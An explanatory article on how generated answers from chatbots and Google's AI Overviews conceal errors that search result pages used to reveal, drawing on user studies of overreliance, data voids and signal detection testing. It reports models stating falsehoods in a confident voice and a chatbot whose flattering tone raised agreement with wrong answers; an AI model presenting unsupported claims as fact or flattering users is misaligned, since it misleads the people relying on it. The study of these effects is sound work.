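# How AI-generated answers hide their errors, and which interface designs help users find them

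## How failed searches showed, and how failed answers came to look like good ones

A generated answer is text that a language model writes in reply to a question, in place of a list of web pages. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT made these answers popular from late 2022, and in 2024 Google began showing them above its ordinary search results across the United States. Some are wrong, but a wrong answer usually has the same length, layout and tone as a right one, so little on the screen helps readers tell them apart.

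When a web search failed, the results page often made it obvious. The page was blank, the titles had nothing to do with the question, or the only site on the subject was one the user had never heard of. A failure signal is anything on the screen that indicates the system may not have found or produced the right answer. Search results pages had many of these signals, mostly by accident. Designers of answer interfaces have since tried to replace them with features such as citations, confidence labels and warnings. Researchers have tested whether these features help people reject wrong answers or only make them more comfortable accepting any answer they see.

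### Why a search can come back empty

A search engine chooses among pages that already exist. Programs called crawlers fetch pages from the web, and the engine builds an index that records which pages contain each word. When someone types a query, the engine looks up the words in the index, scores the matching pages and lists them in order of score. The score depends on how well the text fits the query, how many other sites link to the page, the page's age and many other measures that the companies mostly keep secret.

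If a user searches for a part number in quotation marks and no page in the index contains it, the search engine has no candidates to score and shows no results. Newer engines also match by meaning, so a search for "car" can return a page about automobiles. This makes empty results rarer, because some page is always the closest match. But the closest match can still be far from what the user wanted, and the user can see that from its title.

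A language model has learned from a very large body of text to estimate which token (a word or part of a word) comes next. Given a question, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it picks the token that marks the end of the reply. If the training text covered a subject well, most of the probability may fall on the right word. If it did not, the probability is spread over several words that would all read naturally, and the system still picks one. For example, when a user asks for the birth year of an obscure chemist, the reply includes a year because the grammar of the sentence requires one.

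No step in this loop corresponds to an empty set of candidates. A model can write that it does not know, and developers train models to do so, but it generates that sentence like any other text, only if training has made it a likely continuation. When the model instead presents a false or unsupported statement as fact, people usually call the result a hallucination.

Many answer products now run a search first and give the model the pages it found. The search can still return little or nothing, but the user sees only the text that the model writes afterwards. Popular Science wrote in 2026 that a classic results page shows a lack of information at once, whereas a chatbot is more likely to put together some kind of answer, perhaps from its training data, and present it with confidence.

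### Seven signals on a results page

A search results page can show how well the search went, though few people read it that way. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) name several of the cues it offers, including who published the results and whether they agree, and observe that generated answers offer fewer reliable cues. A fuller list would have seven entries, starting with a page with no results and ending with the inconvenience of having to search again.

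The plainest sign of a failed search is a page with few or no results. Google's long-standing message, quoted by Trusted Reviews, was "Your search did not match any documents". A generated answer has no equivalent of a short list, because the model can write three paragraphs whether a subject has ten thousand pages about it or only one. A vague answer is probably only a weak clue that a subject is poorly covered, because vagueness seems to be common in generated answers. In *Search Engines in the AI Era* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025), 21 people with technical expertise put questions to Google Search and to one of three answer engines (YouChat, Bing Copilot or Perplexity). All 21 complained that the generated answers lacked detail, both on questions from their own fields and on matters of public debate.

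Under each title, a search engine also prints a snippet, a line or two from the page, often with the query's words in bold. Someone who types the name of a drug and a symptom, and finds only the drug in the snippets, can see that none of these pages connects the two. A generated answer will nearly always contain both, because the model repeats the question's terms. It may also connect them in one sentence, and the reader cannot tell from that sentence whether any page does.

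Off-topic titles also disappear in AI-generated answers. A search for a little-known person may return a car dealership and a footballer with the same surname. These results are irritating, but they show the user that the search failed. Every word of a model's reply depends on the question, so the reply stays on the subject whether or not the system found anything about it.

Unfamiliar sites are a subtler warning, because users need to know something about publishers to notice it. Spatharioti and colleagues give the example of the Library of Congress, which a reader might trust more than a domain they have never come across. A generated answer puts everything into one voice. It may include links, but they are less prominent than on a results page, and the ordinary results further down are an imperfect guide to where the text came from. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery,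 2026) found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews, Google's generated summaries, did not appear among the first-page results for the same query. The cited domains were on average more credible than the first-page ones, so readers are not necessarily getting worse sources, but they can see less easily what those sources are.

Many search results also show a date, so a reader who wants this year's tax threshold can skip a page from 2015. A generated answer would state either the 2015 figure or the current one in the same present tense. Some chatbots, as Popular Science notes, answer from training data without checking the web, so the reader has no page date to check.

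A list of search results shows when sources disagree, since one headline may report that a supplement works and the next that it does not. In the study by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 19 of the 21 expert users found that AI answers to debate questions neglected other viewpoints. The researchers had worded these questions to lean one way, as in "Why should zoos exist?" One participant remarked that an answer seemed to conform to the question even though the sources it cited discussed both positives and negatives. This small interview study of three products cannot establish how often answers are one-sided, but it does show that an answer can leave out a disagreement found in the retrieved pages.

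The last signal is the need to rephrase. Traditional search engines often return poor results for long or complicated queries, so people break a task into several simple searches. This takes time, and avoiding it is a large part of the appeal of generated answers. But someone who has reworded a query three times and still found nothing useful has learned that the information may not be there. An AI system gives a full reply to the first wording, so its users don't get the chance to learn this.

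A generated answer removes these signals, and its style can add a misleading one. Sixteen of the 21 experts objected to confident language, which one of them called the "God Voice". They found it even in answers about matters of opinion.

### Failing to find, and finding something false

Most of the seven search signals appear when the engine has no page that answers the question or ranks it too low for anyone to notice. They are less help when a page fits the query well but its content is wrong. The search then returns results, the words match, the title is on topic, and the user has no reason to rephrase. The only possible warnings are an unfamiliar publisher, an old date or a contradictory result nearby, and the reader has to be looking for them.

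One query in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) quoted a phrase from an article alleging that a Covid lockdown was designed to set off nationwide protests. The article was on naturalnews.com, a site with a quality score of zero in the study's data. Google ranked it first each time the researchers ran the search, and the other results generally supported a similar story. The search was a complete success if judged by whether Google found what the query described.

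Google has had separate notices for the two failures, and the one for failures to find came first. On 23 April 2020, in *Getting to great matches in Google Search*, Tucker (2020), a director of product management at Google, announced a message for searches that nothing on the web matched particularly well, starting in the United States. Tucker called it a signal that Google had probably not found what the user was looking for. The message, which came with tips on rewording the search, read "It looks like there aren't any great matches for your search", according to Search Engine Land's *Google launches search tips for when the query doesn't return great matches*, and a spokesperson expected it to appear on a "fairly small proportion of queries". Search Engine Roundtable's *After Testing; Google Launches Search Tips For Queries* (2020) reports that Google had hidden the results in earlier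 tests until the user clicked a button, but the launched version showed them under the message.

The notice for unreliable pages has confusingly similar wording: "It looks like there aren't many great results for this search". According to Google's *Reliable results on Search*, it appears when the company's systems find fewer signs of reliable results than usual. Robertson and colleagues trace it to a 2022 announcement. They also describe a third notice, for fast-changing news, which almost never appeared in their data.

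These notices address data voids, which are queries whose available results are scarce, unstable, or dominated by unreliable or irrelevant sites. To see how often Google warned about them, Robertson and colleagues collected 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media and ran them all in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. About 1% produced a notice, and 98 to 99% of those notices were the message about poor matches. The reliability notice appeared on 0.021% of all queries in the first round, 0.015% in the second and none in the third. The quality of the results had hardly changed, so the researchers suspect that Google dropped the notice around August 2024. The notice was also erratic while it lasted. On average, 3.2% of the queries that had it no longer had it about four hours later.

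Robertson and colleagues then trained a model to recognise the kind of results page on which Google had shown the reliability notice. The model identified 29 to 58 times as many low-quality results pages as Google had labelled. Queries that circulate on social media are not typical of everyday searching, and the model's count depends partly on where its designers set the threshold. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that search engines occasionally warned users when a search had failed but hardly ever warned them about false pages.

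Users do not seem to have been sceptical enough to compensate for this. Robertson and colleagues cite research finding that people widely trust search engines, and two studies of the possible effects of that trust. Aslett and colleagues (2024) reported that searching can increase belief in misinformation, and Epstein and Robertson (2015) reported that search results can influence political preferences. People may well treat a high rank as a sign of accuracy, although search engines also rank results by fit and popularity.

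So the old results page can't be credited with exposing falsehoods. The larger change is in what users see when a search fails. A search engine shows little or nothing, and the user tries elsewhere. A language model may instead write something plausible but false, and people were already poor at noticing false statements.

### From ranked links to written answers

Some signs of a failed search had disappeared before language models arrived. From 2014, Google's featured snippets put a passage from a single web page in a box above the list of results. The passage is copied from the page, so a person normally wrote it, and the site's name appears beside it. But the box gives one source the top of the page, which ten used to share, and pushes any disagreement among the others further down. Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa went further and read out one answer with no list.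 They did keep the most basic sign of failure, because an assistant that found no match for a question would often reply that it did not know or could not help.

Extraction also works only when some page contains a suitable passage. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) recorded both features on about 1,500 queries about baby care and pregnancy. Featured snippets appeared on 32.5% of them and AI Overviews on 84%. The snippets came up for 35% of "when" questions but only 16% of "why" questions, plausibly because a reason is harder to lift out of a page in one piece. A model that composes its own sentences does not need to find a ready passage, and AI Overviews appeared on 80 to 92% of queries whatever the type of question. A missing snippet was a weak warning, but it did sometimes reflect the lack of a ready answer.

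When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it had no access to the web and at first showed no sources. According to Spatharioti and colleagues, Microsoft had made its search tool with a language model generally available by May 2023, and by the end of that year the two search engines that together held over 90% of the market both offered one for free. People had to choose to use these tools until May 2024, when Google put AI Overviews on the standard results page for everyone in the United States.

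Within days users were sharing screenshots of absurd summaries. Some were fakes, but two of the real ones became famous. One suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. The other gave a serious answer to the question "How many rocks should I eat?" MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* reports that some of the advice came from spoof comments written about ten years earlier.

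Google's *AI Overviews*, the company's explanation at the end of that month, presents the rocks question as a true data void. Practically nobody had asked it before, hardly any serious page discussed it, and the summary linked to one of the only sites that addressed it, which belonged to a geological software company and had republished a satirical article. The explanation attributes the glue answer to sarcastic or trolling posts on discussion forums. Cooking sites have plenty of pages about pizza, but serious cooks have no reason to write about glue as an ingredient, so there was little to contradict the joke.

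On a page of links, the glue advice would have appeared as a line from a forum thread, under the forum's name and perhaps with a date from a decade earlier, among recipes that did not mention glue. Most readers could have dismissed it without knowing anything about cheese. The summary repeated the advice without any of that context. A page of links would have helped less in the rocks case, because a reader who checked the source would have found a geology firm, which looks like a respectable authority on rocks.

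Google argued in the same post that AI Overviews generally do not hallucinate in the way other products do, because they are designed to show only information backed up by top web results. When they go wrong, it wrote, the cause is usually a misread query, a missed nuance of language or a shortage of good information. Google was using "hallucinate" in the narrow sense of making something up. Under the broader definition, which covers any false statement that a model presents as fact, the glue answer is a hallucination too. An engineer needs to know whether the model repeated a bad source or made something up, because the first calls for fixing the choice of sources and the second for fixing the model's writing, but the user sees the same confident sentence either way. Google also wrote that its tests found AI Overviews to be about as accurate as featured snippets, though it gave no figures.

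Google made more than a dozen changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries that should get no summary, limited the use of satire and of posts by ordinary users, and restricted the feature where it had proved less helpful. Fortune (2024) reported on 12 June that the glue answer still sometimes appeared. It also cited the marketing firm BrightEdge, which said the share of searches with a summary had fallen from 84% to 15%. Google disputed those numbers and said the firm's queries were unrepresentative.

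When Google withholds a summary, the user sees the old results page, with whatever signals it has, but is not told that a summary was withheld. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* found 157 summaries that Google had generated but not displayed. When a featured snippet was also present, 31% of the withheld summaries were consistent with it, compared with 67% of the displayed ones. Agreement with a snippet doesn't prove accuracy, but the difference suggests that Google withholds weaker answers more often. On seven queries, Xu and colleagues also found a failure message in the page's code, "An AI Overview is not available for this search", that never appeared on the screen.

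By 2026 generated answers were an ordinary way to look things up. Google counted over 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. In July, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said that AI Mode, Google's conversational search, had over one billion monthly users and that Google had merged it with AI Overviews into a single search experience. The separate Gemini chatbot had passed one billion monthly users by late October, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. ChatGPT had reached 1.2 billion users by early November. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying that ChatGPT's search-like queries had grown to roughly one-fifth of Google's volume. OpenAI did not explain how it made that comparison, according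 to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. All of these figures come from the companies themselves, and the user counts overlap.

How often Google shows an AI summary depends heavily on how the query is worded. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an AI Overview on 13.7% of them. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports a rate of 65.6% on 11,500 queries from research benchmarks. The two rates are compatible once questions are counted separately. Among the trending searches, those phrased as questions brought up a summary 64.7% of the time and all others 9.5%. In the benchmark set, requests for simple explanations brought one up 94.6% of the time and retail product searches 17.4%. Xu and colleagues suspect that less experienced searchers are the ones who type whole questions. If so, the people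 with the least practice at judging a results page would also be the most likely to get a written answer above the results.

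## What people do with wrong answers when they no longer search

A reader who doubts a generated answer can rephrase the question or look for the answer elsewhere. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer. Experimenters measure it by giving people questions that a language model usually gets wrong and counting how many people repeat the model's mistake.

### One wrong figure about a car

In spring 2023, Spatharioti and colleagues asked 90 Americans to imagine that they ran a city delivery service and needed vehicles that were roomy but easy to park. From each of five pairs of SUVs, participants picked the one with more cargo space for its length. The researchers randomly assigned 51 of them to use a tool built on GPT-3.5, then the most advanced OpenAI model available to outside developers. The tool answered in prose, without links to sources. The others used a plain search engine built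 on Microsoft's Bing.

GPT-3.5 could handle the first four pairs of cars. Everyone got the same fifth pair, which the researchers chose because the model tended to get it wrong. That pair included a 2020 Toyota 4Runner, and GPT-3.5 often gave its cargo space with the back seats up, although the task called for the space with the seats folded down. This error made the 4Runner appear to have less cargo space than the other car, when it had more.

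On the first four pairs, people using the model chose correctly 95.3% of the time and people using the search engine 92.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model group was also faster, taking about 1.6 minutes per pair instead of 3.4. On the fifth pair, only 47% of the model group chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search group.

Of the 51 people who used the model, 47% chose the right car. According to the query logs, 30 people asked the model a single question. Twenty-three of them got a wrong reply and chose the wrong car, and the other seven got a right reply and chose the right one. Ten people asked twice, and the four who got wrong replies chose wrongly. The remaining 11 asked four or more times, got only accurate replies and chose correctly. None of the 27 people who received wrong information reworded the query or looked up any of the measurements again.

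Whether people saw the error depended on how they asked. Most of the 23 had pasted in the task's question, while the seven had tended to put it in their own words. The eleven were probably asking for one measurement at a time, as people do with search engines. In Bing's records from 2022, 68% of the searches that mentioned both a popular SUV and one of its features were about one car and one feature. Splitting up the question helped the eleven only because they never saw the wrong figure.

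Afterwards, both groups gave the reliability of their results high and almost identical ratings on average. The model's users rated the overall experience 4.41 out of 5, and the search users rated it 3.10. Being misled had evidently not lowered the model users' opinion of the tool, presumably because they didn't know they had been misled.

The fall in accuracy rests on one question and one old model, and participants earned no bonus for being right. Those using the model could check a reply only by asking it again, whereas the search group could open several websites. The experiment still shows that people using the model were no worse at comparing cars, since everyone who got correct figures chose correctly. Their mistakes came from wrong figures, which they had no independent way to check.

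### Fewer people answer "I don't know"

Participants in the car experiment had to choose one of two cars, but in real life people can also decide that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do so when an AI answer is available. Across five online experiments, 3,132 people each got six questions and could decline to answer any of them.

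The researchers needed advice that was nearly always wrong, because following good advice would have been sensible, and a fall in "I don't know" replies would then have been no cause for concern. They asked about small visual details in films, which people rarely describe online, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo* or the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The advice came from StepFun's model Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got these questions wrong. Three better-known models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also got Monica's vehicle wrong but were often right about the other questions.

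The table gives the results for people who had no money at stake. "Declined" covers blank replies and random typing as well as "I don't know".

| Experiment | How the advice appeared | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Live, on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | Recorded, on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | Recorded, on request | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
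| 3 | Recorded, on request | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | Recorded, automatic | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

Press reports such as The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* gave three headline figures: "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The first comes from Experiment 1b, the second combines Experiments 2 to 4, and the third comes from Experiment 2 alone, so they don't describe one group of people. Experiment 2 was the only one that measured confidence, and in it the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 17% to 1%. The researchers suspect that asking people how confident they were encouraged them to guess.

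Experiment 4 most resembles a search page with an AI summary, because the advice appeared without anyone asking for it. Wrong replies, calculated by subtracting the declined and correct ones, made up about 38% of replies without AI and about 92% with it.

The few correct answers in the AI group may not show that people resisted the advice. One of the three recorded suggestions about the turtle was that it is green, and the published answer key accepts "green". If everybody had copied every suggestion, that one alone would have made 5.6% of all answers correct, and the AI group in Experiment 4 scored 7%. The key also accepts some answers that are easy to guess, such as "a car" for Monica's vehicle, so some of the 27% scored without AI probably came from sensible guesses. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that people with AI gave up answers they knew or could have reached, and "could have reached"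 seems the safer reading.

In Experiments 2 to 4, the researchers also paid half the participants according to their answers. These participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so it made sense to answer only if they were more than 50% sure. In Experiment 2, paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100. They usually expected to gain money by answering, but they overestimated how likely they were to be right.

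Money made some difference in Experiment 3, where a reminder of the payments appeared with every question. People asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. The share of questions they declined to answer rose from 2% to 8%, and correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. Paid participants without AI declined 41%. The effect of money on declining was about the same size with and without AI, although the researchers had predicted that AI would weaken it.

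These experiments compare AI advice with no help, so they can't show that AI is worse than a search engine. Someone searching for the turtle might have found a still from the film.

### A search engine next to the chatbot

Some commentators see search engines as the answer to hallucinations, because most people who use a chatbot can also open a search engine and check when they are unsure. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested that idea with 199 people. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer, which included links to sources, and a button that opened a Google search. Participants could also use any other site or chatbot. They agreed to install a browser extension that recorded the pages they opened.

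The chatbot's first answer was right on three of the six multiple-choice questions and wrong on the other three. The wrong answers were plausible. For example, when asked which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths, the chatbot named either the Champawat tigress, which is correct, or the *Anopheles* mosquito, which kills by spreading disease.

Checking was mostly a matter of habit. Eighty-two people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, 63 opened none, and the other 54 opened them for some questions but not others. Yet when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 said they checked only under certain conditions, often when an answer sounded wrong. How an answer sounded was not much of a guide, because people were no more likely to open a web page when the answer was wrong than when it was right. People who trusted chatbots more in general checked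 less.

Opening more web pages wasn't associated with better answers either. People's odds of answering correctly were nearly eight times higher when the chatbot had been right, which was the strongest predictor in the study's statistical model. People who tended to consult other AI tools scored higher, but they did no better on the questions where they consulted more of them than usual. Their higher scores may reflect the kind of person who uses several AI tools more than any benefit from using them.

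General suspicion did not help much either, because people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were better at rejecting wrong answers but worse at accepting right ones. People who trusted the chatbot more showed the opposite pattern. Knowledge of chatbots was more useful. The researchers measured it by asking people how familiar they were with terms such as "hallucination" and "token". More knowledgeable people did better when the chatbot was wrong and not measurably worse when it was right.

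Half the participants got a friendlier chatbot, which gave the same answers with emojis and remarks such as "Amazing question!". They agreed with its wrong answers more often than people with the neutral version did. The estimated effect on right answers was almost as large (0.66, against 0.72 for wrong answers, on the model's scale), though it narrowly missed statistical significance. The friendly tone may therefore have made people more willing to agree in general, whereas Yazan and colleagues treat it as a danger specific to wrong answers. A general effect would be reassurance, meaning a rise in trust or acceptance without any better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

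The study shows that a search button does not get rid of overreliance, but it can't show how much the button helps, because everyone had one. The questions were also unusually hard to check, since the researchers had picked topics on which websites contradict each other or match only part of the question. Many people dropped out when they learned they had to install an extension, so those who stayed may not be typical. A medical study by Kim and colleagues (2024), which Yazan and colleagues summarise, did include a group without AI. Searching the web made people with AI less inclined to agree with it blindly and more accurate, but they still did worse overall than people who had no AI.

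### Why wrong answers get past people

One explanation is that people tend to judge a statement more likely to be true when it is easy to take in, an effect psychologists attribute to processing fluency. Reber and Schwarz reported in 1999 that people judged statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" true more often when the colour of the print made them easy to read. A language model writes clear sentences whether or not they are true, so a reader influenced by fluency would be more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

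The evidence from chatbots is suggestive but indirect. Yazan and colleagues cite Anderl and colleagues (2024), who found that information seemed more credible in a conversation than as static text, and that people were worse at spotting inaccuracies in it. They also cite Mayerhofer and colleagues (2025), who found that some participants thought a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". But a conversation differs from an encyclopedia article in more than ease of reading. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that fluency may explain their own results, but they did not vary it. They acknowledge that people may instead have trusted the AI, or that having an answer ready may have made it feel easier to commit to one.

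Another explanation comes from research on pilots and others who supervise automatic equipment. They can become complacent, monitoring the equipment too little and so missing its failures or reacting late. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that this is more likely when a system is highly reliable, particularly if it doesn't explain what it is doing. In one experiment it describes, people caught more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the job by hand.

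Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that both experts and beginners became complacent when other tasks competed for their attention, and that simple practice did not eliminate the problem. The review also describes automation bias, in which people follow a faulty recommendation or overlook something because the system did not point it out. Neither training nor instructions prevented this bias.

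This could describe the car experiment, where four good answers came before the bad one. But nobody in that experiment got the bad answer first, so we can't tell whether the good ones made people less careful. In the film experiments, the advice was poor from the first question, so people can't have followed it because of a run of good answers. If they were complacent, they were already complacent before the experiment. Yazan and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users trusted chatbots more, and one of their participants wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". But people who already trust chatbots may also use them more.

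All three teams gave people the questions as their main task. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when other tasks competed for people's attention, as they do when someone looks up a fact halfway through writing an email. Everyday overreliance could therefore be worse than these experiments suggest, although none of them tested this.

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) blamed equipment that gives its operators too little feedback. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated for the plane's tendency to turn right until it could correct no further. The plane then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control. Norman imagines that if the first officer had been flying by hand, he would have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", alerting the crew while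 they still had time to find out what was wrong.

Norman's argument does not require a machine. In 1979 a small airliner crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, possibly from a heart attack. The first officer called out that the plane was too low and got no reply, but this captain hardly ever replied, so the silence did not seem unusual. Similarly, a chatbot's confident tone is uninformative because it hardly varies.

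An answer product that searches the web, finds little and still lets the model write a full reply is somewhat like the silent autopilot. But the autopilot kept the plane level for a while, whereas an unsupported reply may be wrong from its first sentence. Norman also relied on accident reports and thought experiments, and did not compare crews with and without better feedback. Spatharioti and colleagues ran a small test with generated answers in a second experiment, and found that colouring doubtful figures led more people to ask again.

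Norman did not think that displaying more information would be enough. Autopilots moved the same control wheels that the pilots used, so the crews could have seen the corrections, but nothing drew their attention to them. More alarms would not help either, because cockpits already had too many unreliable ones. Norman later wrote that automation was most dangerous when it was "mostly there", because the people supervising it would become complacent and expect it to do its job.

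### Questions chosen to make models fail

Experimenters choose questions that models get wrong because ordinary questions would produce too few errors to study. Such questions are getting harder to find. Yazan and colleagues planned to take all their questions from a public collection on which search chatbots had done badly, but found that newer models could answer most of them. They kept one and wrote the other five.

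Results obtained this way estimate what people do when an answer is wrong, but not how often answers are wrong, and both numbers are needed to decide whether people would be better off searching. In the car experiment, people with the model scored 3 points higher on the easy pairs and 46 points lower on the hard one. At those rates, the model's users would make worse choices overall if more than about 6% of comparisons were like the 4Runner one. The 3-point advantage may be due to chance, in which case an even lower error rate would be enough to make their choices worse. Speed also matters, and someone choosing a film may reasonably accept a few more mistakes to save half the time. Slides on a NASA website describe a similar trade-off for automation in general, where a system that does more of the work brings greater benefits when it performs correctly and greater problems when it fails.

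The choice of questions also affects which errors people see. Hardly anyone knows the colour of the turtle in *Momo*, and the wrong figure for the 4Runner was a real measurement of the same car, so thinking harder would not have exposed either mistake. Google's advice to put glue on pizza was much easier to reject, so the acceptance rates in these experiments probably don't apply to absurd answers. They may better predict how often people accept newer models' errors, if those models mostly fail on obscure details, but nobody has tested this on a representative sample of those errors.

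People still accept wrong answers from an AI that is sometimes right. Marcoccia and colleagues describe work in which Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly varied whether the AI was right. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect. The Next Web reports that they accepted wrong answers 80% of the time. Yazan and colleagues cite a fact-checking study by Si and colleagues (2024) in which people with a chatbot's help were about as accurate as people reading Wikipedia passages, and faster, but did worse when the chatbot's explanation was wrong.

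Marcoccia and colleagues say it is unknown whether people would say "I don't know" just as rarely if the advice were usually right. If they did, answering would often be sensible, and only the occasional wrong answer would do harm. Even Yazan and colleagues, who mixed right and wrong answers, made half of them wrong. Ordinary users probably meet errors much less often, and rare errors are harder to stay alert for.

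## How to test whether a display exposes errors or only reassures

If people accept fewer wrong answers after a company adds a confidence label, the label may have helped them spot mistakes, or it may have made them warier of every answer, including the right ones. To find out which, a tester has to measure how often people accept wrong answers and how often they accept right ones, both with and without the label.

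### Setting up the test

The first step is to choose questions that most people can't already answer, because people who know the answers will catch errors whatever the display. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, wrote 32 two-choice questions from facts in National Geographic children's books and tested them on 50 people who had no AI. They kept 12 questions, each of which fewer than half the group answered correctly.

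This removed the well-known facts, but it also left questions whose wrong answer sounds more plausible to most people. A success rate below 50% on a two-choice question means that most people's hunch is wrong. In the main experiment, when participants saw an answer with no explanation or links, they agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and only 67.2% of the right ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this result to their choice of questions. Other testers could keep questions that people answer correctly about half the time without help, or sample from the queries their product receives.

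Next, testers add seeded errors, which are wrong answers included on purpose to count how many people detect them. Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why the right option was correct and, separately, to explain why the wrong option was correct. Each question therefore had a right and a wrong version, and participants were randomly assigned one of them. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, instead used eight medical questions with one model-written answer each, four right and four wrong. Because those right and wrong answers belong to different questions, one set may be harder than the other. A product team could combine the two methods by collecting real mistakes from its own system and writing a correct version of each.

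The kind of error used in a test also affects the result. Three of the 12 wrong explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment contradicted themselves. One described skin as containing a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People answered correctly 30.3% of the time when a wrong explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it did not. A test full of contradictions would make almost any display look good. Errors that nobody could check are not useful in a test either. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* used a letter-finding task in which careful participants could verify the machine's output.

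The text of each answer should be identical in every design, so that the effect of the display can be separated from the effect of the wording. Villavicencio and colleagues showed the same answers to four groups of 48 people. Three groups saw different displays of the model's uncertainty, and the fourth, the control, saw none. The control is necessary because people reject some answers regardless of the display. One drawback of fixed answers, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge, is that participants can't ask the model follow-up questions as they would in ordinary use.

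For each answer, the tester records whether the person accepted it, whether they checked it and how long they took. Villavicencio and colleagues put links and a Google search panel on the page and logged their use. Kim and colleagues logged clicks on links but asked people not to search the web. That restriction would be a poor choice for testing a display meant to encourage checking. Some tests allow "not sure" as a reply. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, reported these replies separately instead of counting them as yes or no.

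### What ratings and overall accuracy leave out

Asking people whether they trust an answer page is much easier than seeding it with errors, but people often give good ratings to features that mislead them. When Kim and colleagues added explanations to bare answers, ratings of how well the answers were justified rose from 2.58 to 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones. People's confidence in their own final answers rose in both cases. A satisfaction survey alone would have favored the explanations, even though people agreed with slightly more of the wrong answers (82.8%, up from 78.2%) as well as more of the right ones (78.2%, up from 67.2%).

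Trust ratings are somewhat related to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between people's ratings of their reliance on an AI and how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation. But this measure of behaviour counts good and bad advice alike, and a person who follows all of it will probably also report high trust.

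People may also be unable to report what has changed. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 participants used a diagnostic aid that became less reliable over four blocks of cases. Their trust ratings fell, but only 12.5% said afterwards that they had noticed the aid getting less reliable. Half the participants also gave a diagnosis before seeing the advice, and their confidence in these diagnoses fell even though the diagnoses had not got worse.

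Overall accuracy can hide whether a display exposes errors, because it combines the display's effect when the AI is right with its effect when the AI is wrong, and the two can cancel out. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several ways of presenting a fact-checking assistant. Some of those that helped people most when the assistant was right also hurt them most when it was wrong, so overall accuracy stayed flat. Even when overall accuracy rises, most of the gain may come from questions the AI got right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's two best candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, a gain that could have been due to chance.

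### Separating discrimination from readiness to accept

Psychologists have a standard method for this problem, called signal detection theory. It describes any task in which someone has to decide from uncertain evidence whether something is present, such as whether a blip on a radar screen is an aircraft or, in this case, whether an AI-generated answer contains an error.

We can model a reader as feeling some doubt about every answer and rejecting any answer that causes more doubt than a set threshold. Wrong answers cause more doubt on average, but the two groups overlap because some wrong answers sound fine and some right ones sound odd. A display can change what the reader rejects either by moving the two groups further apart, so that wrong answers stand out more, or by moving the threshold, so that the reader rejects more or fewer answers of both kinds.

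Two proportions are enough to estimate both. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong answers that people reject. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of right answers that they reject. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Any spreadsheet can calculate it. The two measures are then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

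c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

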